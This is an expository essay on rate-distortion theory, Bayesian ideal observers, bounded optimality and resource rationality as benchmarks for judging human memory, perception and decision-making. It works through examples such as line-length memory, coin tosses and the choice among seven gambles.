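# Rate-distortion theory and bounded rationality as standards for judging perception and cognition

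## How to judge a mind that has limits

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how accurately a system can reproduce something when it can carry only so much information. Claude Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s for communication systems, and psychologists have since applied it to memory, perception and choice. Bounded rationality, a looser term, means rational behavior by agents with limited knowledge and computing power. Both ideas are relevant to judging minds because no brain can register, remember or work out everything. A mistake alone therefore does not show that a mind works badly, and its performance should be compared with the best that any system with the same limits could achieve.

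Suppose a person sees a 24 cm line on a screen for about a second and, after a blank interval, tries to draw a line of the same length from memory. The lines in the session average 20 cm, and the person draws 22 cm. Errors toward the average are common, and are called the central tendency bias. They occur with other magnitudes too. Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, describe an earlier experiment in which people reproduced the sizes of fish-shaped silhouettes and, over time, drifted toward the mean size. Such an answer may be the best the person could have given, even though it looks like a defect.

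Suppose the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and memory adds a random error to each length, also with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The remembered length of this line is 24 cm. Someone who always reports the remembered length will have an average squared error of 4. But lines near 20 cm are more common than long ones, so a remembered length of 24 cm more often comes from a shorter line remembered as too long than from a longer line remembered as too short. With these numbers, the best answer is 22 cm, halfway between the remembered length and the average length of 20 cm. Answering this way every time biases the answers toward the average but cuts the average squared error from 4 to 2.

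This only shows that the person made good use of the trace. It doesn't show whether a memory of that size could have kept a sharper trace, because the blur was a given in the calculation. The bias also doesn't prove that anyone did the calculation, since an unstable memory can produce much the same bias as a well-tuned one. *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory* presents a model of a brain circuit in which the content of memory sometimes slips to an item from the recent past. These slips shift the average of many answers toward the mean, even though no single memory slides there gradually. The model builds on an experiment with rats comparing sounds, in which silencing one brain region, the posterior parietal cortex, weakened the pull toward both the average and recent sounds.

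### Two standards without limits

The usual account of rational choice is expected utility theory. A prospect P is a list of possible outcomes x, each with a probability p, and its value is

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where u(x) measures how good the outcome is for the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is simply money, the bet is worth €5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and it is worth nothing, so a rational person prefers the first bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the formula its foundation in 1944. They proved that it represents the preferences of anyone who meets three conditions:

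- Ordering: the person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

The counterpart in the study of perception is the Bayesian ideal observer, a calculated agent that makes the best possible use of the information it receives. Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance*, set out how to build one. The researcher specifies how common each state of the world ω is (the prior) and how probable each state makes the sensory input z (the likelihood). Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each state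 given the input: p(ω | z) is proportional to p(z | ω) · p(ω). The ideal observer then picks the response r with the highest average utility:

r_opt = argmax over r of Σ u(r, ω) · p(ω | z)

where the sum runs over the states ω. Even this observer makes mistakes. If a target appears on one trial in ten and the goal is simply to be right, the ideal observer reports a target only when the input is more than nine times as probable with a target as without one. It will miss some faint targets, and those misses are part of the best possible performance.

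Both standards leave something out when used to judge real minds. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage noticed one omission, the cost of computation. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, makes the same point about everyday decisions, where the time spent calculating can outweigh the gain from a better choice.

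Sometimes the calculation is out of reach at any price. It seems reasonable that nobody should hold inconsistent beliefs. But the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts, pointed out that a person with just 140 logically independent beliefs faces about 1.4 × 10⁴² checks, enough to occupy an ultra-fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, which cannot be right, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The large number is 2¹⁴⁰, the count of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

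### Simon's proposal

In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, urged economists to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rationality that fits what organisms can actually know and compute. The classical rules require a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs and, in the version above, a probability for each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that what theorists call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism", because an animal's computing power limits what it can do, just as its top speed does. He tried the idea on two middle-game positions in chess. There are roughly 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but a search for clearly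 won positions needed to consider fewer than 100. Simon allowed that people's shortcuts may fall short of the best even at the level of complexity they can handle. The stronger idea that people should be judged against the best performance possible within their limits came later.

### Putting a number on what a memory keeps

To use that yardstick one has to state the limit exactly, and information theory offers a way. It starts from a source, the distribution that generates the things to remember. Let the source be four lines, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm long, all equally likely. The entropy of the source measures how uncertain one is about which line will appear:

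H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

If the four lines are equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. If one line appears half the time, another a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth each, entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because the source is more predictable and there is less to remember.

A channel is any process that turns an input into an output with some probability, written p(output | input). Sims, Jacobs and Knill, in *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory* (2012), treat visual working memory, the short-lived store of what one has just seen, as a channel that carries information across time. Imagine two such memories for the four lines. Memory A returns the right length 85% of the time and each of the three wrong lengths 5% of the time. Memory B retains only whether the line belonged to the shorter pair or the longer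 pair, but never gets that wrong. The mutual information between input and output, or rate, is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) · p(y | x) · log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

which equals the uncertainty before seeing the output minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Memory B starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and leaves 1, so its rate is 1 bit. Memory A leaves about 0.85 bits, so its rate is about 1.15. Capacity is the largest rate a system can sustain. For a quantity that varies continuously, as real line lengths do, perfect reproduction would take infinitely many bits, so a memory with finite capacity is bound to lose something.

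Memory A has the higher rate, but which memory is better depends on the loss function, or distortion, which assigns a loss to each combination of true input and output. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, A loses 0.15 per line on average, while B has to guess between two lengths and loses 0.5. If the loss is the squared error in centimeters, B does better. A's occasional mistakes can be as large as 3 cm, and its average loss is 0.5. B can answer with the midpoint of the two lengths, 1.5 or 3.5 cm, and loses only 0.25, with fewer bits. Given a source and a loss function, rate-distortion theory gives the lowest rate at which any channel can keep average loss down to a chosen level.

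The 24 cm line shows what this adds to the Bayesian analysis. Under the earlier assumptions, the memory trace carries half a bit of information about the length. Suppose the lengths vary three times as much, with a standard deviation of 6 cm. If the blur in memory stays at 2 cm, the ideal observer's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) rises only from 1.4 to 1.9 cm. If memory is still limited to half a bit, the smallest achievable typical error rises to 4.2 cm. Bates and colleagues explain that a limited capacity has to cover the whole range of stimuli and so gets "spread thinner" as the range grows, whereas conventional Bayesian models make no assumption about capacity. Those models do include some limits, as when Geisler and colleagues allow the optics of the eye or noise in retinal cells to shape the input before the optimal calculation begins. But someone whose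 typical error tripled in the wider range would look much worse by the fixed-blur standard, even if they were doing as well as possible with half a bit.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of analysis for an information-processing system: the computational level (the problem it solves and what counts as a solution), the algorithmic level (the representations and steps it uses), and the implementation level (the physical machinery). Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, recalls Marr's example of a bird's wing. Aerodynamics places conditions on anything that flies, so one can learn what a wing must do before studying its anatomy. Expected utility and the ideal observer belong to the computational level, so they do not describe how a brain stores a line. A capacity limit is a fact about the lower levels, but the theorist includes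 it in the statement of the problem.

### Three meanings of "normative"

Researchers call all these standards normative, but they use the word in at least three senses. In the most modest sense, a normative standard is a benchmark. Geisler and colleagues use the ideal observer partly as a benchmark for real performance, not as a model of real observers, and it usually has no free parameters. If a person's average squared error for the lines is 2.5 and the ideal observer's is 2, the difference measures how far the person falls short of the ideal, but it does not explain the shortfall or show that anyone is at fault.

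Scientists can also assume optimality to predict and explain behavior. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a method of predicting what people do by working out what would be optimal for their goals in their environment. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes several uses of such assumptions. A scientist may want to explain a trait by its optimality, defend the empirical claim that cognition is close to optimal, or just find a good starting point for developing models. Fleig-Goldstein adds that the assumptions can also yield evidence when behavior departs from the optimal prediction. Even if the first model is wrong, the mismatch can reveal a hidden limit, which scientists then add to the next model.

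In the strongest sense, a standard is a claim about how people ought to think. Baron insists that such a standard needs a justification independent of what people do. Anyone who assumes that people are rational and derives the standard from their behavior will conclude that they are rational and need no help. Elqayam and Evans go further and criticize the practice of judging human thought against any normative system, partly because it encourages people to infer "ought" from "is". Even if people answer 22 cm, and 22 cm minimizes squared error, it does not follow that they ought to care about squared error.

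The meanings are easy to confuse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends modeling people as making the best use of limited thinking, and says this approach has "normative appeal" because it tries to make sense of humans as rational creatures. That is a reason to like this kind of explanation, but one can accept it and still doubt that people ought to think as the model predicts.

### The argument in steps

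The case for judging minds by the best performance under their limits rests on five premises.

1. Minds have limits on what they can take in, hold and compute.
2. A standard for judging a mind should respect those limits.
3. Researchers can measure the limits.
4. Researchers can compute the best performance possible under them.
5. Comparing real performance with that best is informative.

Nobody seriously disputes that the mind has limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, later work that puts the figure nearer four, and experiments in which people could track only four or five moving objects. It also warns that "limitation" can mean either a fact, such as that a young child cannot run a mile in under four minutes, or a judgment, such as that the child is "not an excellent runner". Only factual limits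 can be built into a standard for judging a mind without prejudging the result.

Baron would object to the second premise. He keeps the unlimited model for evaluation and deals with limits in what he calls prescriptive models, which are designs for helping real people do better. On this view a quick rule of thumb can be good advice, but it is still judged by how well it scores on the unlimited standard. Philosophers who theorize about ideal agents have a related defense. They argue that physicists begin with frictionless models, and that a person whose beliefs are more nearly consistent does seem more rational. But physicists then add friction and count the result as an improvement, while many philosophers treat the ideal as final. The practical reason for putting limits into the standard itself is that, without them, a mind can seem worse when only the task has become harder, as happened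 with the wider range of lines.

Counting items is not a simple way to measure capacity. According to *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli*, people can perfectly identify only a handful of line lengths but thousands of letters and words, so a limit found with one kind of material may not apply to another. Sims and colleagues propose bits as a common unit and point out that the size of a person's errors determines the minimum information rate their memory must have. But if a researcher infers the capacity from the errors and then judges the same errors against that capacity, the person will always appear optimal. The researcher therefore has to test the estimate on new data, such as a different range of lengths.

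Computing the best possible performance is easy for a task with four lines but may be infeasible for a career decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that many decision problems people face are computationally intractable to solve optimally. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes how an agent with limited resources should best depart from full Bayesian inference and whether any efficient algorithm can achieve that ideal. To use the optimum as a benchmark, a researcher only needs to be able to find it for a simple laboratory task. Someone who claims that minds reach the optimum must also explain how they find it.

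How to interpret the comparison with an ideal observer depends on what "normative" means. Sims and colleagues use the word in an explanatory sense. On their view, when people do nearly as well as the ideal observer, their behavior can be explained as a sensible response to the information they had and to known limits on processing. A close match supports that explanation only to the extent that other mechanisms would have produced different behavior, and at least one other mechanism would also produce the pull toward the average.

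## The rate-distortion function and the best limited channel

To find the best performance possible at a given capacity, rate-distortion theory holds two things fixed, the source p(x) and the loss function L(x, x̂), where x is the true input and x̂ the output. It then compares every possible channel. For each level of average loss D, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all channels p(x̂ | x) whose average loss is at most D

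We look for the channel that carries the least information because the limit on loss already ensures that the output is good enough, and the rate is the information needed to meet that limit, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*. If capacity is fixed instead, as it presumably is for a given person, the useful quantity is the lowest average loss at that rate, which *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the distortion-rate function.

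The curve never rises as D grows, because any channel that meets a strict limit on loss also meets a looser one. It is also convex, meaning that it never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. If a fair coin toss decides which of two channels on the curve to use for each input, the average loss is halfway between the losses of the two channels. Someone who sees both the coin and the output learns, on average, an amount halfway between the two rates. They can't learn more from the output alone, so the lowest rate at the halfway loss is at or below the midpoint of the line. Convexity means that capacity has diminishing returns, with the first bit removing at least as much loss as the second, and usually more.

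### The form of the best channel

To find the best channel, put a price on loss. Choose a negative number s and minimize

I(X; X̂) − s · (average loss)

Since s is negative, loss adds to the total. The algebra is simplest with information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Let q(x̂) be the overall frequency of each output. A small increase in p(x̂ | x) changes the total in proportion to

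p(x) · [ ln( p(x̂ | x) / q(x̂) ) − s · L(x, x̂) ]

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another for the same input can't lower the total. The bracket must therefore have the same value for every output the channel uses. Setting it equal to a constant for each x and solving gives

p(x̂ | x) = q(x̂) · exp( s · L(x, x̂) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The number s turns out to be the slope of the curve, so −s is how many nats one saves by tolerating one more unit of average loss.

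In this formula, the factor q(x̂) makes outputs that are common overall more likely, whatever the input. The exponential makes errors with large losses rarer than errors with small ones. If s is close to zero, the output hardly depends on the input, and if s is very negative, the channel nearly always gives the output with the least loss.

We can apply this to the two memories for lines of 1 to 4 cm. Memory A gave each wrong length equally often. If every error has a distortion of 1, this is the optimal form, so no memory could make as few errors at a lower rate. Memory B never confused the shorter pair of lines with the longer pair, but the exponential is never zero, so B can't be optimal for squared error. Some other channel achieves a lower squared error with the same single bit.

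### Computing the curve

The formula for the channel contains q, and q depends on the channel. In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found a way around this circularity, which Krishnamachari sets out in full:

1. Choose a value of s, and start by giving every possible output the same frequency q(x̂).
2. Use the formula to compute the channel p(x̂ | x) from the current q.
3. Pass the source through this channel and work out how often each output now occurs. This is the new q.
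4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing. The channel's rate and average loss give one point on the curve.
5. Start again with another s to get another point.

No step of the procedure can increase the sum of the rate and the weighted loss, and because the problem is convex, the procedure can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

The four lines can serve as an example, with squared error as the loss, the same four lengths as possible answers, and s chosen so that exp(s) is one half. Each extra unit of squared error then halves an answer's weight. For the 1 cm line, the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm have losses of 0, 1, 4 and 9, which give weights of 1, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/512. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 64%, 32%, 4% and 0.1%. After the same calculation for the other lines, step 3 gives new overall frequencies of about 23% for each of the end answers, 1 and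 4 cm, and 27% for each of the middle ones. The middle answers become more frequent because they are rarely far wrong, and their frequencies rise further on the next pass. The frequencies settle at 8% for each end answer and 42% for each middle one. The final channel has a rate of 0.41 bits and an average squared error of 0.70.

For a 1 cm line, that channel outputs "2 cm" about two thirds of the time and the correct length only a quarter of the time. No channel restricted to these outputs has a lower squared error at that rate, even though this one looks like a poor memory.

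Psychologists can do this with the Adaptive Computational Cognition Lab's *Code for Rate-Distortion theory*, which takes a source, a loss function and a capacity, and returns the best channel. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applies the same loop to actions, replacing loss with utility to compute the choices of an agent with limited capacity.

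### A coin

For a few sources the curve has a simple formula. Take a fair coin and a loss of 1 for each toss reported wrongly, so that D is the proportion of errors. Before the report, uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit. After it, the only thing left to know is whether the report is wrong, and if that happens with probability D the remaining uncertainty is at most

H(D) = −D · log₂ D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D)

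The report must therefore supply at least the difference, and a channel that flips each toss with probability D supplies exactly that much:

R(D) = 1 − H(D)

Reporting fair coin tosses without error takes 1 bit per toss. With half a bit per toss, the lowest possible error rate is about 11%. With 0.19 bits it is 25%, and with no information it is 50%, the same as guessing. The first 0.19 bits therefore halve the error rate, and removing the remaining errors takes another 0.81 bits.

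With a biased coin, the best channel's errors are less symmetric. If heads come up 30% of the time and the target error rate is 10%, Krishnamachari's formulas give a minimum rate of 0.41 bits, and the best channel reports heads on only 25% of tosses. It reports a quarter of all heads as tails, but fewer than 4% of tails as heads. Someone testing such a system would find that it underreports the rarer outcome, but this is how it keeps total errors to 10% at the lowest possible rate.

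### A bell curve

Let the source now be a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation σ, and let the loss be squared error. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ · log₂(σ² / D), for D up to σ²

or, solved for the loss, D = σ² / 2²ᴿ. Each extra bit cuts the average squared error to a quarter and the typical error to half. If σ is 10, the variance is 100. One bit leaves an error variance of 25, and two bits leave 6.25.

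The best channel moves each input toward the mean by a fraction D/σ² of its distance from the mean, and adds noise. At one bit, this fraction is a quarter. If the mean is 50 and the input is 70, the outputs average 65, with random scatter of about 4.3 around that value. At two bits, the fraction is a sixteenth, and the outputs average 68.75.

The pull toward the mean comes from the distribution of the source, as it did in the Bayesian analysis of the 24 cm line. For any output, the true value should be equally likely to lie above or below it; otherwise a different output would do better. Since inputs cluster around the mean, this requires outputs to vary less than inputs. A system that makes the best use of its capacity can therefore show a constant bias toward the mean. The amount of bias depends on the capacity, so one can look for it in people's answers.

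The formula also settles the question left open about the 24 cm line by showing that no other memory with the same half bit could have kept a better trace. The lengths had a variance of 4, so the lowest possible average squared error at half a bit is 4/2, or 2, which the blurred memory already achieved.

### What Shannon proved

Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, proved that R(D), defined so far only in terms of probabilities, also limits how fast a communication system can send symbols. If a channel can carry C bits per second, nobody can send more than C/R(D) source symbols per second through it while keeping average loss at or below D. For example, a channel with a capacity of 100 bits per second can carry at most 200 coin tosses per second if no more than 11% may be wrong.

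He also proved that it is possible to get as close to this limit as desired, but only "by sufficiently long block codes". A block code collects a run of inputs, picks one entry from a fixed list of reproductions for the whole run, and sends that entry's number.

It isn't obvious why waiting should help when the tosses are independent. The simplest way to use half a bit per toss is to send every second toss exactly and guess the rest. Half the guesses are wrong, so 25% of all reports are wrong, compared with the minimum of 11% given by the curve. Krishnamachari shows that no code for blocks of two tosses can do better than 25%. One bit for two tosses allows only two possible reports, each matching one of the four sequences exactly. The other two sequences must each have at least one error in two tosses, so the average error rate is at least 25%.

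Another scheme groups the tosses in threes and sends only which side came up more often. The receiver then reports three heads or three tails. Two of the eight possible sequences are reproduced exactly and the other six have one error each, so 25% of reports are again wrong, but the rate has fallen from half a bit to a third of a bit per toss. Longer blocks come closer to the curve's 0.19 bits. In a very long block, nearly every sequence has about the same proportion of heads, so one list of reproductions can include a close enough match for almost all of them.

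The required rate can approach the theoretical limit slowly as blocks get longer. For the coin that lands heads 30% of the time, suppose we allow each block a one-in-ten chance of having more than 10% errors. Blocks of 100 tosses then need about 0.07 bits per toss above the theoretical minimum of 0.41, according to the approximation Krishnamachari presents. For most sources, this excess shrinks with the square root of the block length, so halving it requires blocks four times as long.

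### One stimulus at a time

Marzen and DeDeo (2016), in *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs*, point out that a sensor reaches the rate-distortion bound only in the limit of "arbitrarily large delays between sensing and action". If brains must respond to each stimulus as it arrives, as when an animal meets a predator, it may seem unfair to judge them by this bound.

Shannon's result that codes can approach R(D) depends on waiting to encode many inputs together, but his result that no code can do better holds even for a code used once, as MIT's *Rate distortion* lecture notes state. Marzen and DeDeo apply this limit to a model in which m sensory neurons each either fire or stay silent during a time step of a few milliseconds, so together they can signal at most m bits per step. If R(D) is 10 bits and the animal has four such neurons, it needs at least 2.5 time steps per input on average.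 R(D) also sets a minimum on the energy needed to run the sensor. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) describes such limits as independent of mechanism.

If a person's performance lies on the curve for a capacity that researchers have measured separately, nobody with that capacity could do better, however long they waited. If it lies above the curve, the person may be using the capacity badly, or may be doing worse only because they have to answer at once.

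How much worse performance is without long blocks depends on the kind of limit. Blocks are necessary when the limit is on the number of exact bits that can be stored, as with the half-bit budget for coin tosses. But a noisy device that flips 11% of tosses at random also carries half a bit per toss, and it reaches the curve while handling one toss at a time. The blurred memory for lines does the same. Engineers call this source-channel matching, which means that the noise suits the source and the loss, so no code is needed. If mental capacity is a limit on mutual information, the objection about long blocks matters little. It matters much more if capacity is a limit on the number of distinct states, or if the available noise doesn't suit the source and the loss.

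Another reply is that brains can use many neurons in parallel instead of waiting a long time. Kostal and Kobayashi (2019), in *Critical size of neural population for reliable information transmission*, examined how many neurons this would take. They simulated noisy neurons in 50-millisecond time windows and treated a group of n independent neurons as a block of length n. A single neuron had a theoretical capacity of about 17 bits per second. They then calculated how fast a group could transmit while keeping the chance of decoding a message wrongly below one in ten billion.

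Above a critical size of 236 neurons, the achievable rate grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Below that size the rate fell off quickly, and very small groups could transmit nothing at that level of reliability. At the critical size, each neuron contributed about 11 bits per second, well short of its capacity. Many brain areas have far more than 236 neurons, so the result gives some reason to think that large populations can work near their theoretical limits without long delays.

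It answers only part of the objection, though. Kostal and Kobayashi studied error-free transmission over noisy neurons, not the compression of a source with some tolerated loss. They assume independent neurons and an ideal decoder, and hardly any perceptual judgments need such a low error rate. More importantly, extra neurons lengthen the block of signals but not the block of stimuli, because one line on a screen is still a single draw from the source. A scene with many edges and patches is closer to a block, since the visual system could in principle encode them together.

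### Judgments that carry two or three bits

Mathematicians have recently worked out much more about what happens when there is only one input. In *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026) replace mutual information with a new measure that reflects the number of bits needed to describe a single output. With this measure, the rate-distortion function for a fair coin is the straight line 1 − 2D instead of the curve 1 − H(D), so half a bit per toss gives 25% errors. Sending every second toss and guessing the rest looked wasteful, but it has the same error rate and is therefore the best one can do when coding tosses singly.

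They also show that, for any source and any loss, the length of the shortest single-shot description (measured by its entropy) exceeds their function by less than 2.45 bits. This bound is strong for a photograph but not useful for a coin toss, which takes only 1 bit to report exactly.

Kostina (2026), in *Single-shot lossy compression*, reaches a similar position from a stricter requirement, that the loss must never exceed a set threshold. Let R be the smallest mutual information that meets the requirement. The best single-shot code then has an entropy between

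R and R + log₂(R + 1) + 1.44 bits

The proof of the upper limit uses a simple code. The sender and receiver share a long list of random candidate answers, and the sender transmits the position of the first one that is close enough to the input. If close answers are common, the position is usually a small number that takes few bits to write.

When R is 100 bits, the upper limit is about 108 bits, and the difference hardly matters. The limit is 6.4 bits when R is 3 bits, and 5.0 bits when R is 2 bits. Kostina concludes that mutual information is a reasonable stand-in for description length as long as the information content is not too low. For the usual requirement on average loss, *Pointwise Redundancy in One-Shot Lossy Compression via Poisson Functional Representation* (2024) gives an upper limit of R(D) + 2.01 bits, provided that something other than the message marks where the message ends.

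These guarantees are weak for many laboratory judgments of a single length, loudness or brightness. A ceiling of 5 bits, for example, barely constrains a 2-bit judgment. The guarantees have to cover every possible source, but for a particular source one can often calculate directly how far performance must fall short of the rate-distortion bound. For the earlier Gaussian source, with a standard deviation of 10, suppose that memory has only two, four or eight distinct states, each of which represents a range of values and gives one answer. The table compares the typical error of the best such memory with the bound.

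| Capacity | Rate-distortion bound | Best memory with a fixed number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (2 states) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 bits (4 states) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 bits (8 states) | 1.25 | 1.9 |

Answering at once increases the error moderately. The typical error is 37% above the bound with four states and 49% above it with eight. The four-state memory, which can hold 2 bits, performs as well as an ideal channel with about 1.5 bits, and the eight-state memory, which can hold 3, performs as well as one with about 2.4. This loss of roughly half a bit is far smaller than the general guarantees would allow.

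For judgments this coarse, a typical error a third or a half above the bound is therefore weak evidence that someone is using their capacity badly. The researcher should also calculate the best single-shot performance for the kind of limit they are assuming, whether that is a number of states or a noisy signal. The choice also affects estimates of capacity. Applying the Gaussian formula to the errors of the four-state memory gives an estimate of 1.5 bits. Someone who knew that the memory had four states would put its capacity at 2 bits and conclude that it falls short of the optimum, although no other way of using four states would reduce its error.

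## Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Thinking takes time, and people can perform only certain mental steps. Such limits are hard to express in bits, but several theories build them into the definition of rational behavior. These theories are easy to confuse, so it helps to apply them all to one problem. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a person choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

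For example, suppose a gamble's average payoff is equally likely to be any value from $0 to $10. The person has to look at a gamble before choosing it, can go back to an earlier one, and loses 20 cents' worth of time with each look.

### Four standards for one choice

Simon called this person's strategy satisficing, which means taking the first option that reaches an aspiration level, here $5. On average this person looks at two gambles and earns $7.08 after paying for the looks. Someone who looks at all seven and takes the best earns an average of $8.75 before costs and $7.35 after them. Satisficing does slightly worse here because $5 is too low an aspiration level, and the idea of satisficing does not itself include a way to set that level.

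Anderson's rational analysis has six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Model the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make only minimal assumptions about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behavior from steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare this prediction with the evidence.
6. If the prediction is off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Fleig-Goldstein explains that Anderson wanted to assume only "minimal" limits, meaning those that hold for every physical agent, such as being unable to finish a computation that needs more time than the universe has. Comparing seven gambles is easy by that standard, so if we ignore the time it takes, rational analysis predicts that people will choose the best one. If they stop at the second, the researcher revises the assumptions about their goals or usual environment. For example, good offers in everyday life may tend to disappear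 while people keep looking.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of bounded optimality in artificial intelligence research in the 1990s. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would do better on average. Some program always meets this standard, even if no real machine can be perfectly rational.

Suppose the machine can look at one gamble at a time and remember the best so far. If the best so far is worth r dollars, one more look improves on it by (10 − r)²/20 dollars on average. At 20 cents a look, this gain equals the cost when r is 8. The best program therefore stops at the first gamble worth at least $8, and if there is none, takes the best of the seven. It earns $7.79 on average after costs, more than either of the other strategies. If a look costs 80 cents, the best aspiration level falls to $6, and the person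 who settles for $5 earns only 9 cents less than the best program. Satisficing can be bounded-optimal, but only if the aspiration level suits the cost of looking.

Resource rationality applies bounded optimality to people. Here the machine is the human brain, and psychologists have to find out which operations it can perform and how long they take. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a mind that can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem directly.

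### The best mind and the best heuristic

Lieder and Griffiths define the resource-rational mind for a brain B in an environment E as

m* = argmax over m in M_B of E[ u(l_T) ]

M_B is the set of minds that the brain could support, and l_T is the sequence of situations the person lives through until death at time T. The function u assigns a value to that life, and the average covers the lives that could unfold in the environment. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking, because the world changes while the person deliberates and thinking too slowly makes their life worse.

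Nobody can work out the best mind for an entire life. If life divides into separate episodes, though, one can look for the best heuristic, or mental strategy, for a single decision:

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[ u(result) ] − E[ cost(t_h, ρ, λ) ] }

H_B is the set of heuristics the brain can execute. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t_h), which mental resources it ties up (ρ), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere (λ). The cost term is necessary because time spent on one decision is not available for later ones. For the gambles, u(result) is the payoff and the cost is 20 cents per look. People do not know their environment exactly, so Lieder and Griffiths also give a version that averages over all environments compatible with the information that experience and evolution have supplied.

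They turn the definition into a research method with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of cognition solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms the mind might use, the costs of running them, and the value of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Test its predictions against data.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

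The main difference from Anderson's method is the second step, which includes specific mental costs in the theory from the start. Lieder and Griffiths present this mainly as a way to discover how people think. Whether people ought to think that way is a separate question.

In one application, which resembles the seven gambles, participants chose among bets whose payoffs were hidden in boxes, and clicked on a box to reveal a payoff. Each bet's payoff depended on a random event, such as the color of a ball drawn from an urn, and participants knew the probabilities. A computer search for the best strategy found that when the stakes are low and one event is much more likely than the others, it is best to check only the payoffs for that event and take the first bet that pays enough. Researchers had not described this heuristic before. A later experiment found that people use it specifically in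 the kinds of problems where it is optimal. This is better evidence for the theory than an explanation of a familiar bias, because researchers derived the strategy from the theory before anyone had observed it.

The method also shows where people fall short. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their mental steps matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual decisions, such as judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people gathered too much evidence before answering. Judged by their errors alone, they might have seemed too hasty.

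### Information limits as a special case

The formula for the best heuristic includes rate-distortion theory as a special case. In this case, each heuristic is a channel, H_B contains every channel whose rate is at most C, thinking carries no penalty, and utility is the negative of the loss. The best heuristic is then the channel in H_B with the lowest average loss. The rate limit can also be replaced by a penalty of 1/(−s) units of loss per nat of information. The formula then gives the weighted sum used earlier to derive the best channel.

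Allowing every channel under a given rate is a strong assumption, because it puts no limit on how complicated the rule connecting inputs to outputs can be and ignores the computation needed to apply it. In the gambles example, measuring mental effort in bits gives a very different picture from counting looks. If someone always finds the best of the seven gambles, their choice carries 2.81 bits of information about the gambles on offer. The satisficer who waits for $8 makes only about four looks on average instead of seven, but their choice still carries 2.72 bits. Satisficing therefore reduces the number of looks by more than two fifths but the information by only about 3%.

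The two kinds of limit also lead to different behavior. In the best information-limited channel, every gamble has some chance of being chosen, and its payoff affects that chance. Making the fifth gamble more attractive would therefore make people with this limit slightly more likely to pick it, but it would not affect a satisficer who had already stopped at the second.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs argued for using a single information limit across all of cognition. They complained that resource-rational models of decisions assume limited time, models of memory assume limited storage, and models of reasoning assume a limited number of variables. If researchers can choose a new constraint for each task, their theories will have little in common and may amount to "just-so" stories. Limiting mutual information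 in every model would prevent this. The three had already applied the idea to visual memory and were extending it to learned behavior. A chess player, for example, can't store the best move for every position, but can store a compressed policy such as "control the center of the board", which should also work in unfamiliar positions.

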